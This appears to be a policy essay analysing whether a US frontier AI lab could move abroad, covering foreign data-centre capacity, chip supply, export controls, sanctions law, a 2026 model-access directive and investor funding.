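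Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest American one, while Nebius has its headquarters in Amsterdam. A contract with Nebius does not necessarily avoid US jurisdiction, because Nebius also builds in the United States. It owns 22,500 Nvidia chips at a site in Vineland, New Jersey, probably for Microsoft's use. US law applies to that building and its chips even though the owner is Dutch.

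Anthropic Direct, the company's programme to lease data centres through partners it chooses, goes further than switching cloud providers. Forlini reports that Anthropic began signing commitments for it around the end of September 2026 and will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years, before interest. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $38 billion to build, including $26 billion for servers and networking, so the rent would equal the construction cost of roughly 3.3 gigawatts. The actual capacity could be smaller, since rent usually has to cover more than construction, or larger if the landlords expect to earn money from the sites after five years.

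Anthropic expects Direct to make up a growing share of its compute spending. Anthropic would then depend less on its competitors, but it would still need chips. Its largest infrastructure partner in 2026 is Broadcom, which is also American and could provide up to $42 billion in financing.

These alternatives have not yet reduced the big companies' share of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX and all neoclouds, Chinese companies and foreign governments owned the other 29%.

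Having more suppliers gives a lab more bargaining power with each of them. An official in Washington who wanted to cut off the lab's compute would have to contact six companies, where three might once have been enough, but all six would have to respond.

### Foreign projects and when they will be ready

Dozens of projects outside the United States are intended to reach gigawatt scale. The table lists some of the main ones and a few smaller sites already in operation. Dates for Saudi Arabia, India and South Korea come from plans that Epoch AI recorded in 2025, and some are its own rough guesses.

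| Site | Capacity | Online | Owner of the chips or site | Chips, and any reported US terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 200 MW, then 1,000 MW | December 2026, then about January 2028 (projected) | Probably G42 | Nvidia; reported allowance of 100,000 chips a year |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Up to 500 MW | About 2030 | Humain | Nvidia |
| DataVolt, Neom, Saudi Arabia | 300 MW, then 1,500 MW | 2028, then about 2031 | DataVolt | Undisclosed |
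| Fluidstack campus, France | 1,000 MW | 2028 | Unsettled | Probably Nvidia |
| EuroHPC public supercomputers | About 57,000 accelerators | Operating | European public bodies | Mainly Nvidia and AMD |
| EU AI gigafactories | Unsettled | 2028 at the earliest | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| CoreWeave, Norway | 42 MW | July 2025 | CoreWeave | Nvidia |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 473 MW | Operating | Unknown | Nvidia |
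| Reliance, Jamnagar, India | 1,000 MW | 2027 | Reliance Industries | Nvidia |
| Planned cluster, South Korea | 3,000 MW | 2028 | Private investors | Undisclosed |
| Firmus, Melbourne | 41 MW | August 2026 | Firmus | Nvidia |

The Gulf has the most ambitious plans. Stargate UAE is the first part of a campus in Abu Dhabi that may eventually reach 5 gigawatts. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that in October 2025 G42 was also in advanced talks with Google and Microsoft. American companies are therefore expected to run this foreign-owned site and use its capacity.

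Stargate UAE also depends on American permission. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* cites reports of export agreements that would let G42 or Oracle acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Firmus's site in Melbourne fits 18,400 current-generation chips into 41 megawatts. At that density, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would hold about 90,000 chips, nearly a year's allowance. The allowance counts chips regardless of how powerful each one is, so how tightly it limits the rest of the site depends on Nvidia's next chips.

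Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, plans up to 500 megawatts of Nvidia-based capacity, starting with 18,000 chips. According to *Top Data Center News for 17th-22nd November, 2025* (Oladimeji, 2025), xAI also agreed in November 2025 to build a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with Humain. An American company would be central to that project too.

Gulf projects have a mixed record on deadlines. A similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, is more than a year late and now due in December 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found inconsistencies between satellite pictures and official announcements about Ajman and SpaceX's first Memphis site. Epoch AI's projection for Stargate UAE relies on a picture from November 2025, and Epoch AI still listed the campus at zero megawatts as of 23 November 2026.

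That picture predates the war between the United States and Iran. On 1 March 2026, after the United States launched Operation Epic Fury, Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's data centres in the Middle East. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and that the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported US military and intelligence work. If that is true, a data centre with no American operator might be somewhat safer, but a lab's investors would probably not want to risk $38 billion of hardware on that assumption.

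Europe is safer but has much less compute. In March 2026, Leicht wrote in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that the public AI machines in EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, had about 57,000 accelerators in total. If each were as fast as an H100, the total would be about 7% of what Anthropic has at Amazon's Indiana campus, and many are older. At that time, the 1-gigawatt French project had only a memorandum of understanding, and the EU had not yet called for proposals for its gigafactories, the large public-private centres meant to follow.

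Lower spending explains part of the gap. Froman writes that Europe has announced about $47 billion for AI infrastructure, while American companies planned to spend at least $650 billion in 2026 alone. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the European sum would pay for about 1.2 gigawatts if all of it went on data centres. Private projects are larger, and Europe 2031 forecasts gigawatt sites in France and Portugal by 2031 and sites above 500 megawatts in several other countries, including Britain and Norway.

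Malaysia already has a large working site, which Europe lacks. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that a campus in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, has 584,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. But nobody outside the deal seems to know who owns the chips. If the owner is American or Chinese, a lab trying to avoid dependence on either country would be no better off there.

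### Chinese chips

Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all the leading chips for these companies and others. So a French company can own a data centre in France and still need hardware that the United States can restrict. The only large-scale alternative is Chinese hardware, and Huawei is its leading supplier.

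Huawei doesn't make nearly enough AI chips to replace Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that it will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips. China's own developers would presumably want most of what Huawei makes. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That works out to about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or about one seventeenth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

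A lab that moved to Huawei's chips would also have to adapt its software, as with any switch to a different chip. The move would give the Chinese government leverage over the lab in place of the US government, which would make little sense for a company whose complaint about Washington was state interference.

### How long a lab would have to wait

Suppose a lab wants 3 gigawatts of computing capacity outside the United States and China, from non-American suppliers. Three gigawatts is modest for a frontier lab at the end of 2026, since OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts a year earlier.

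Europe 2031 forecasts that the continent will have about 2 gigawatts of AI capacity by the end of 2026 and almost 21 gigawatts by 2031. It counts almost 24 gigawatts of large announced projects outside Europe, the United States and China. If those other countries also have 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026, and everyone finishes their announced projects by the end of 2031, the combined total would rise from 4 gigawatts to 45, equivalent to steady growth of about 62% a year.

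The next step is to exclude American operators, which held 56% of the value of AI projects abroad in Richardson and colleagues' sample. That leaves 44%. The last step is to assume that the lab can rent a quarter of what remains, which would make it by far the largest customer in the market.

| End of year | Capacity outside the US and China (GW) | Without US operators (GW) | The lab's quarter (GW) |
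| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 2027 | 6.5 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 2028 | 10.5 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| 2029 | 17.1 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| 2030 | 27.7 | 12.2 | 3.0 |
| 2031 | 45.0 | 19.8 | 5.0 |

On these assumptions, the lab would wait four years. If it could somehow rent half of the non-American capacity, it would have its 3 gigawatts around the middle of 2029. If all the unidentified operators were American, a quarter of the remaining capacity would still be only about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2031. The estimate is also generous because it assumes that every announced project is built on time, and judging by Ajman, some will probably be late.

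Building new sites might be faster than waiting for existing ones. Workers began clearing land for Stargate UAE in June 2025, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that it will reach 1 gigawatt in January 2028, about 31 months later. At that pace, a rich host country that started three such campuses in January 2027 could have 3 gigawatts by August 2029, for about $114 billion. The power would have to be ready and the chips would have to arrive on time. The US government would also have to let Nvidia deliver the chips, even though the purpose of the project would be to help an American company escape US law.

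Frontier computing capacity would keep growing while a lab moved abroad. OpenAI's Stargate sites in the United States alone should pass 9 gigawatts by 2029. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has been doubling every ten months, and at that rate it will grow about ninefold between late 2026 and the summer of 2029. A lab that completed its move that summer with 3 gigawatts would be far behind the frontier.

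Leicht reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic without the arithmetic, after some Europeans suggested in early 2026 that the company should leave the United States over its dispute with the Pentagon. Leicht thought even new clusters with full political support would come online far later than the American projects already under construction. That still seems right, but the argument is about speed, so it gets weaker each year that other countries keep building. In the forecast, non-American capacity abroad is enough for one or two labs of today's size by 2031. Whether that is enough for a frontier lab depends on how much compute such a lab needs by then, which nobody knows.

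### Why American labs build abroad anyway

American labs have practical reasons to put data centres in other countries, apart from any wish to escape the law. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, connecting a large site to the grid can take years in some parts of the United States, permits and environmental reviews add delays, and equipment and skilled construction workers can be scarce.

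Residents have also begun to resist data centres, objecting to their use of electricity and water, their effect on power bills, and the small number of jobs they create. Some counties have imposed moratoriums on new construction, and bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing in some states with bipartisan support. Other states are considering new taxes on data centres' energy use. Political Wire reported that voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject in November 2026.

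Countries in the Gulf and elsewhere offer cheap energy, quick permits and subsidies. A lab can accept such an offer and train its models there, and it also has a reason to serve foreign customers from nearby sites.

This pressure is easy to overstate, however. According to Brookings, the United States is still among the fastest countries in the world at getting power to a new site. Developers there are also quicker than those in most large economies to put power plants next to data centres, so they can avoid waiting for the grid. The sites that Epoch AI tracked in September 2026, most of them American, were on course to grow from 13 gigawatts to 31 by January 2028. Local opposition might move projects to another state more often than it moves them abroad.

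Brookings is more concerned about what happens if the work does go abroad. In August 2026 it began a nine-month project on the subject with a paper describing four kinds of risk. Spies or insiders could steal model weights or chips, or sabotage a site. A host government could use its own laws to demand data or change how a company operates. If enough American AI work depended on a few foreign sites, the host could use them as leverage in a dispute. Someone could also attack the buildings, as Iran did. Air defences and underground construction would help, but they are expensive and might not stop a sustained attack by cheap drones.

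The paper is a research plan, so it does not yet estimate how likely any of this is. Brookings wants to work out which kinds of computing can safely go to which countries, and under what conditions. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supports the project, and Google could have an interest in the findings because it builds data centres around the world, though the paper does not obviously favour or oppose building abroad.

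Most of these risks would be worse for a lab that left the United States. An American company with a data centre in Abu Dhabi can ask the US government for help if the host country demands its data, and it can move work back to Texas. A lab that had left to escape US government control might have neither option. Leicht recommends that allied countries host more American AI infrastructure because it would give them leverage over the labs, including the ability to switch off a data centre if a company broke its promises. Leicht tells labs worried about this that any government can do the same, so they are better off with data centres under more than one government.

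A lab can follow that advice without leaving the United States, and would probably use American operators and American chips. The US government would lose some physical control over those sites but keep its authority over the companies that run them. If officials heed Brookings' warnings, they may attach stricter conditions to such projects, and a lab that later wanted to leave would then find less capacity available abroad.

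## How the US government could stop a lab from leaving

The US government could stop an AI lab from leaving more easily than it could seize one, because officials can give orders to the companies that supply the lab's computing power, chips and banking. Those suppliers would have to obey even if they wanted to keep the lab as a customer. Seizing a lab would be legally difficult. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not take over private steel mills without authority from Congress, and Redwood Research notes that the parts of the Defense Production Act that would allow expropriation have expired.

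US sanctions on individuals abroad give an idea of how this works. In August 2025 the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal closed his accounts.

In Redwood Research's February 2026 essay, Anders Woodruff argues that the government has enough leverage to keep any frontier lab in the country. It can use export controls to stop a lab from shipping its chips abroad, and IEEPA, a law on economic emergencies, to block the payments and transfers a move would require. A lab is too big to move secretly, and it would lose its competitive position if it started again abroad without its American assets. Woodruff expects officials to use these powers because a frontier lab's departure would be front-page news for weeks, as it would be if Lockheed Martin announced a move to Canada.

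### Shipping chips and renting them from abroad

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of advanced AI chips, and the president can tighten its rules without asking Congress. Woodruff is therefore right that the government could stop a lab from shipping its own hardware abroad. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips, and either could move its head office to Toronto and keep using the same machines over the internet. It is less clear that export law would let the government forbid the rental.

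The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). A statement from Senator McCormick's office (2025) about the Senate version said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains AI models remotely. The bill was still pending at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

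In November 2026 BIS restricted some remote access without the new law. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, a supplier needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows they will go to a data centre providing significant compute to certain foreign companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

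The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. OpenAI was using more than two thousand times the threshold at the end of 2025, so any frontier lab the rule covered would be far over it.

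The rule wouldn't cover a lab that moved to Canada, France or the United Arab Emirates, because none of these countries is under a US arms embargo. It may not even stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Ohio. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the rule as applying to data centres anywhere, but a licence is needed only for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. Chips that a cloud company buys and installs in the United States seem to involve none of these.

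However, the rule does make the location of a lab's headquarters legally important. Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the user has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. If Anthropic moved its head office to Toronto, it would lose this exemption, and a foreign landlord would find it harder to install new chips for it in Malaysia. BIS has confirmed in guidance that it already treats Chinese companies' subsidiaries as Chinese wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). It could write a similar rule for a lab that had left the United States.

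### Copying the weights

Woodruff also writes that moving a lab's intellectual property abroad would be illegal, but that overstates the published rules on model weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration created an export control category for the weights of some advanced models as part of its AI diffusion rule, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and BIS formally removed the category in November 2026. No entry on the control list now names model weights, so a lab could probably copy its weights to most allied countries without a licence.

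BIS could impose a licence requirement in a day by sending the lab an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). Weights are also the part of an AI model that fits export law best. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them the actual technology item, whereas a customer who queries a model never receives the technology.

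But the letter might arrive too late to stop a lab from sending its weights abroad. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, take up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. Some copies of Claude's weights are already abroad because Amazon serves the model from data centres in Europe and Japan, but Amazon controls those copies.

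A lab could escape the controls by posting its weights online and downloading them in Toronto, because US export rules exempt most published technology and software. But every competitor could download them too, so this would make sense only for a lab that cared more about leaving than about its business.

Even a lab that copied its weights would have only its current models. To keep up, it would have to train new ones, which would take chips and money, and both are much easier for the government to control than weights.

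### Blocking the money

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the government its broadest power over a departing lab. Once the president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, the government can block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A lab would need many such transactions to leave, including buying land, paying a foreign data centre or transferring its assets to a new parent company. The government would have even more power after the move, because the lab itself would be foreign. Treasury could then freeze its US property and forbid American companies to serve it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services.

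Anthropic presumably holds most of its $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments through American institutions. If Treasury froze that money, Anthropic couldn't use it to pay salaries or build a new data centre. Foreign banks would be reluctant to risk US penalties by helping. In 2014, the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling dollar payments in violation of US sanctions.

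To use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president would have to identify a foreign threat. That would be easy if the lab were going to China, but the government could not plausibly call Canada a threat. It could argue instead that hostile countries could more easily steal the lab's models there. There is some precedent for using IEEPA to restrict what Americans do with their own money. In 2023 President Biden used it to limit American investment in Chinese chip and AI companies, on the theory that the investment would help China's military. Courts have rarely questioned a president's judgement that an emergency exists.

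The Supreme Court limited IEEPA in February 2026, when it ruled 6–3 that the law doesn't authorise tariffs. Woodruff considers this irrelevant because tariffs are taxes, whereas a departing lab would face an outright prohibition. IEEPA explicitly lets the president "block" and "prohibit" transactions but doesn't mention tariffs or taxes. The Court also upheld a president's use of IEEPA to control frozen Iranian assets in 1981. Still, three of the six justices in the tariff majority reasoned that a president can't claim a power of such economic importance unless Congress has clearly granted it. A lab could argue that an emergency law aimed at foreign threats doesn't clearly allow the president to stop an American company from reorganising itself.

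IEEPA also has an exemption for "informational materials" such as books, films and news, and courts have interpreted it broadly. In 2020 two federal courts relied partly on this exemption to stop the Trump administration from using IEEPA to ban TikTok. One company has argued in court that Anthropic's models and their outputs qualify, and Harvard Law Review finds that claim arguable. If judges accepted it, the president couldn't use IEEPA to stop a lab from sending its weights abroad.

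This would help a departing lab very little. The exemption doesn't cover chips, leases or most bank transfers, and the law behind ordinary export controls has no equivalent exemption. Commerce could therefore restrict the weights while Treasury blocked the money. IEEPA's travel exemption might be more useful, since it bars the president from using that law to stop a lab's employees from buying plane tickets.

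### Leaving secretly or starting again

Woodruff thinks it is practically impossible for a lab to leave before officials could respond, because a move would involve hundreds or thousands of employees and very large transfers of money. Chip smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time, but a frontier lab would have to move millions. A standard Nvidia server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so a million H100s in such servers would weigh around 16,000 tonnes. Cloud companies would also notice if a customer started shutting down its work on their machines.

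The employees could leave without the company. Researchers already move from American labs to foreign ones such as Mistral, and the US government hasn't objected. If most of Anthropic's staff resigned and started a new company in Paris, they would take a lot of knowledge with them, but no weights, no chips and not much money. Woodruff accepts that the measures in the essay probably wouldn't stop individuals from leaving with their own money, but doubts that what they remember would be enough to compete with the American labs.

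A more patient lab could leave its existing chips behind and buy new ones. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so in a move that took several years, access to new chips would matter more than keeping the old ones. Most of the new chips would be made in Taiwan, but US export rules also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology or software. The November 2026 rule kept the worldwide version of this control for advanced computing chips.

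Huawei is the best example of what export restrictions can do to a company. The United States restricted exports to it in 2019 and then extended the restrictions to foreign chips made with American technology, and TSMC, its main chip manufacturer, stopped supplying it in September 2020. Huawei survived, but it had a huge domestic market and the support of a government that was building its own chip industry, and a lab in Toronto would have neither. A lab would probably have to wait about four years for enough non-American computing capacity abroad even if Nvidia and TSMC were allowed to supply it, and it might never catch up if they weren't.

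### The export control directive of June 2026

The government has not had to stop a lab from leaving, but in June 2026 it showed how quickly it can give one an order. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against its use for hacking. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company an "is informed" letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered access by every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had withdrawn both models for all users.

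Officials were responding to a report that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", or a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the method revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find, but it complied the same evening. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties.

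Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) dates Jassy's discussion with officials to 12 June. In both accounts, which rely on unnamed sources, Jassy was worried about frontier models in general, not only Anthropic's. Without denying the accounts, Amazon said that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

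So Amazon very probably did raise the concern, but it may not be solely responsible for the directive. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials. The National Security Agency had reportedly been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, partly because Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos than the government had approved. None of these accounts shows that Jassy asked for export controls.

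A lab planning to move abroad could not count on a supplier like Amazon to keep the plan quiet. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, yet it told officials about a problem that left Anthropic without its best products for more than two weeks.

The directive's legal basis was weak. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce relied on its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might help foreign military intelligence. That rule concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the directive covered foreigners from all countries. Commerce also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export, contrary to three of its own published opinions. This is a stretch, according to Harvard Law Review, because under the rules someone inside the United States "exports" technology to a foreigner by releasing it to them, and a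 Fable user never sees the model's weights or code.

The same rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. This weakens a reply Commerce might have made, that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation).

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. On 26 June, Commerce exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos restrictions, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days (Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026). Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

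An order against a departing lab would have a stronger legal basis if it covered the weights rather than customers' access. It would also be hard to challenge, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to sue federal agencies. A lab could still claim that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime or risk prosecution.

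The June directive is weaker evidence that the government could hold a lab for years. It lasted less than three weeks, and even that hurt the United States. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, cited it as a reason not to depend on a single option, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* quotes a Deutsche Bank strategist who warned that businesses can't rely on something a government might switch off. The Chinese lab Z.ai released a model the day after the directive and advertised that anyone could download it.

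Many of these problems came from cutting off customers. An order that kept Anthropic's weights and money in the United States but let it keep serving foreign customers would anger far fewer people, so the government could probably maintain it for longer.

Keeping restrictions on foreign employees in place would do more damage. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that up to 70% of technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born, and conclude that such a ban locks most of the labs' engineers out of their own models. That probably overstates the problem, since citizens and permanent residents are exempt wherever they were born. But a lab that lost even a fifth of its researchers would have trouble functioning, and those researchers would have a new reason to work abroad.

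### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in 2026 also tested how far officials can turn suppliers against a lab. After Anthropic refused in February to lift its restrictions on military use of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had never applied to an American business. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic.

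Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military. If the Pentagon had enforced that announcement, they would have had to choose between their military contracts and Anthropic, which might have lost most of its computing power. The formal designation in March was much narrower. It stopped defence contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work but let them use it in other work, and the cloud companies continued to supply Anthropic and sell its models.

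Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case. In June, when Anthropic was still fighting the designation, Rozenshtein called it legally dubious.

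The episode shows that an administration may attack a leading American lab over a contract dispute, and that a court can intervene within a month. It doesn't show that officials would stop a lab from leaving, because they were trying to remove Anthropic from government work, not to keep it in the country. Still, I doubt that even an administration this hostile would be glad to see the company go, and many officials would doubt it too. The same government soon decided that Anthropic's models were too dangerous for any foreigner to use, which is hard to reconcile with letting another country have the whole company.

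### Whether officials would use these powers

Woodruff expects officials to act because both parties want to keep the American lead in AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called AI dominance a national security imperative. The Biden administration's diffusion rule would have required some companies to keep at least half their computing capacity in the United States. Woodruff expects the government to block moves to allied countries too, and the June directive supports this, since it made no exception for allies.

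One objection is that the US government might let Anthropic move to Canada, since it already lets Nvidia sell chips to China, its main rival. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain advanced chips to China.

Woodruff considers this only weak evidence. When Nvidia sells a chip abroad, its profits and jobs stay in the United States, and officials can say that the sale makes other countries dependent on American technology. Officials can also stop future sales, whereas it would be hard to make a lab come back. These differences are real, and the November 2026 rule is consistent with them. It tightened access for Chinese companies but exempted American ones from the new licensing requirement in five countries, which suggests that the administration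 is happy for American companies to operate abroad as long as they remain American. The Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP praised the rule for protecting America's lead in AI (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

But the chip sales show that these controls depend heavily on what the president wants at the time. Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in exchange for 25% of the revenue. A president who makes deals like that might also let a lab move part of its business to a friendly country for a price. Woodruff's argument is therefore stronger for a sudden, hostile departure than for a gradual move the White House has approved.

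China has already tried to stop an AI company from leaving its control. Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and many of its staff from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more. China's commerce ministry began reviewing the deal in January 2026 under its rules on exports, technology transfers and overseas investment. In March the authorities reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China, and in April the government prohibited the acquisition and ordered the companies to undo it. Manus had far less to move than a frontier lab would, because it was much smaller and relied on other companies' models, but moving its headquarters still didn't free it from the Chinese government. A US president would have more trouble keeping a lab's founders in the country, since American courts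 would be unlikely to allow a travel ban without criminal charges. The founders could probably leave, but the government could stop the company from moving its money and chips abroad.

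## Private funding from US and foreign investors

Even if officials left a departing lab alone, it would soon need more money. By July 2026, OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data centre commitments (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), and Anthropic's commitments are larger. Revenue will cover some of this, but both companies have also depended on investors, and together they raised or announced about $285 billion of private funding between March 2025 and November 2026.

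Most of that came from American companies and funds, but the Japanese group SoftBank alone supplied about $60 billion to OpenAI. Foreign money is therefore already important to the labs. It hasn't drawn them abroad, partly because the foreign investors with the most to spend are happy to spend it in the United States.

### How investors put a large round together

A company raising $30 billion first agrees on a share price with one or a few lead investors, who examine its accounts and negotiate the terms. Other investors then buy shares on mostly the same terms. The company usually announces a "post-money" valuation, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, including the new ones. Dividing the amount raised by this valuation gives the fraction of the company sold. When Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, it sold about 6.7% of its shares.

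No venture capital firm could fund a round of this size alone, so the labs raise money from several kinds of investors. Mutual fund managers such as Fidelity and T. Rowe Price invest other people's savings, and sovereign wealth funds invest for governments. OpenAI also raised $3 billion from individuals through banks in early 2026, according to Capital Brief.

The largest investments come from the labs' suppliers. Amazon and Nvidia together provided $80 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion round in March 2026. In May, three makers of memory chips, Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, bought shares in Anthropic. A supplier can justify paying more for the shares than a pension fund would, because it also profits from what the lab buys. If the lab moved and switched suppliers, the original supplier would lose one of its reasons to invest.

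Many of these investors pay in stages. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that Amazon would invest $15 billion at first and another $35 billion when certain conditions were met. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) described those conditions as a stock market listing or a technological milestone. Amazon redacted the details of the conditions from its filing, but GeekWire found that reaching the milestone could oblige Amazon to pay on five business days' notice. Amazon has since invested the full $50 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI still hasn't listed its shares, so either it reached the technological milestone or Amazon decided not to wait for the conditions to be met.

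Investors can also set conditions on a company's legal structure. When SoftBank led OpenAI's $40 billion round in March 2025, it reserved the right to invest $10 billion less if OpenAI failed to restructure its for-profit business by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. An investor could similarly require a lab to remain an American company, or to move to Abu Dhabi, as a condition of funding.

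### The main rounds of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI was valued at $157 billion in October 2024, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026), and its valuation had risen about eightfold by November 2026. Anthropic's valuation rose almost sixteenfold between March 2025 and May 2026. The table leaves out sales of existing shares, which bring the company no money, and lists only some investors in each round.

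| Lab and date | Amount | Post-money valuation | American investors | Foreign investors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | Microsoft, Thrive Capital, Coatue | SoftBank (Japan), about $30 billion |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed, Fidelity, General Catalyst | None prominent |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ, Fidelity, Lightspeed | GIC (Singapore), Qatar Investment Authority, Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan (Canada) |
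| Anthropic, February 2026 (Series G) | $30 billion | $380 billion | Coatue, Founders Fund, Microsoft, Nvidia | GIC and Temasek (Singapore), MGX (UAE), Qatar Investment Authority |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | Amazon ($50 billion), Nvidia ($30 billion), Microsoft | SoftBank ($30 billion), MGX, Temasek |
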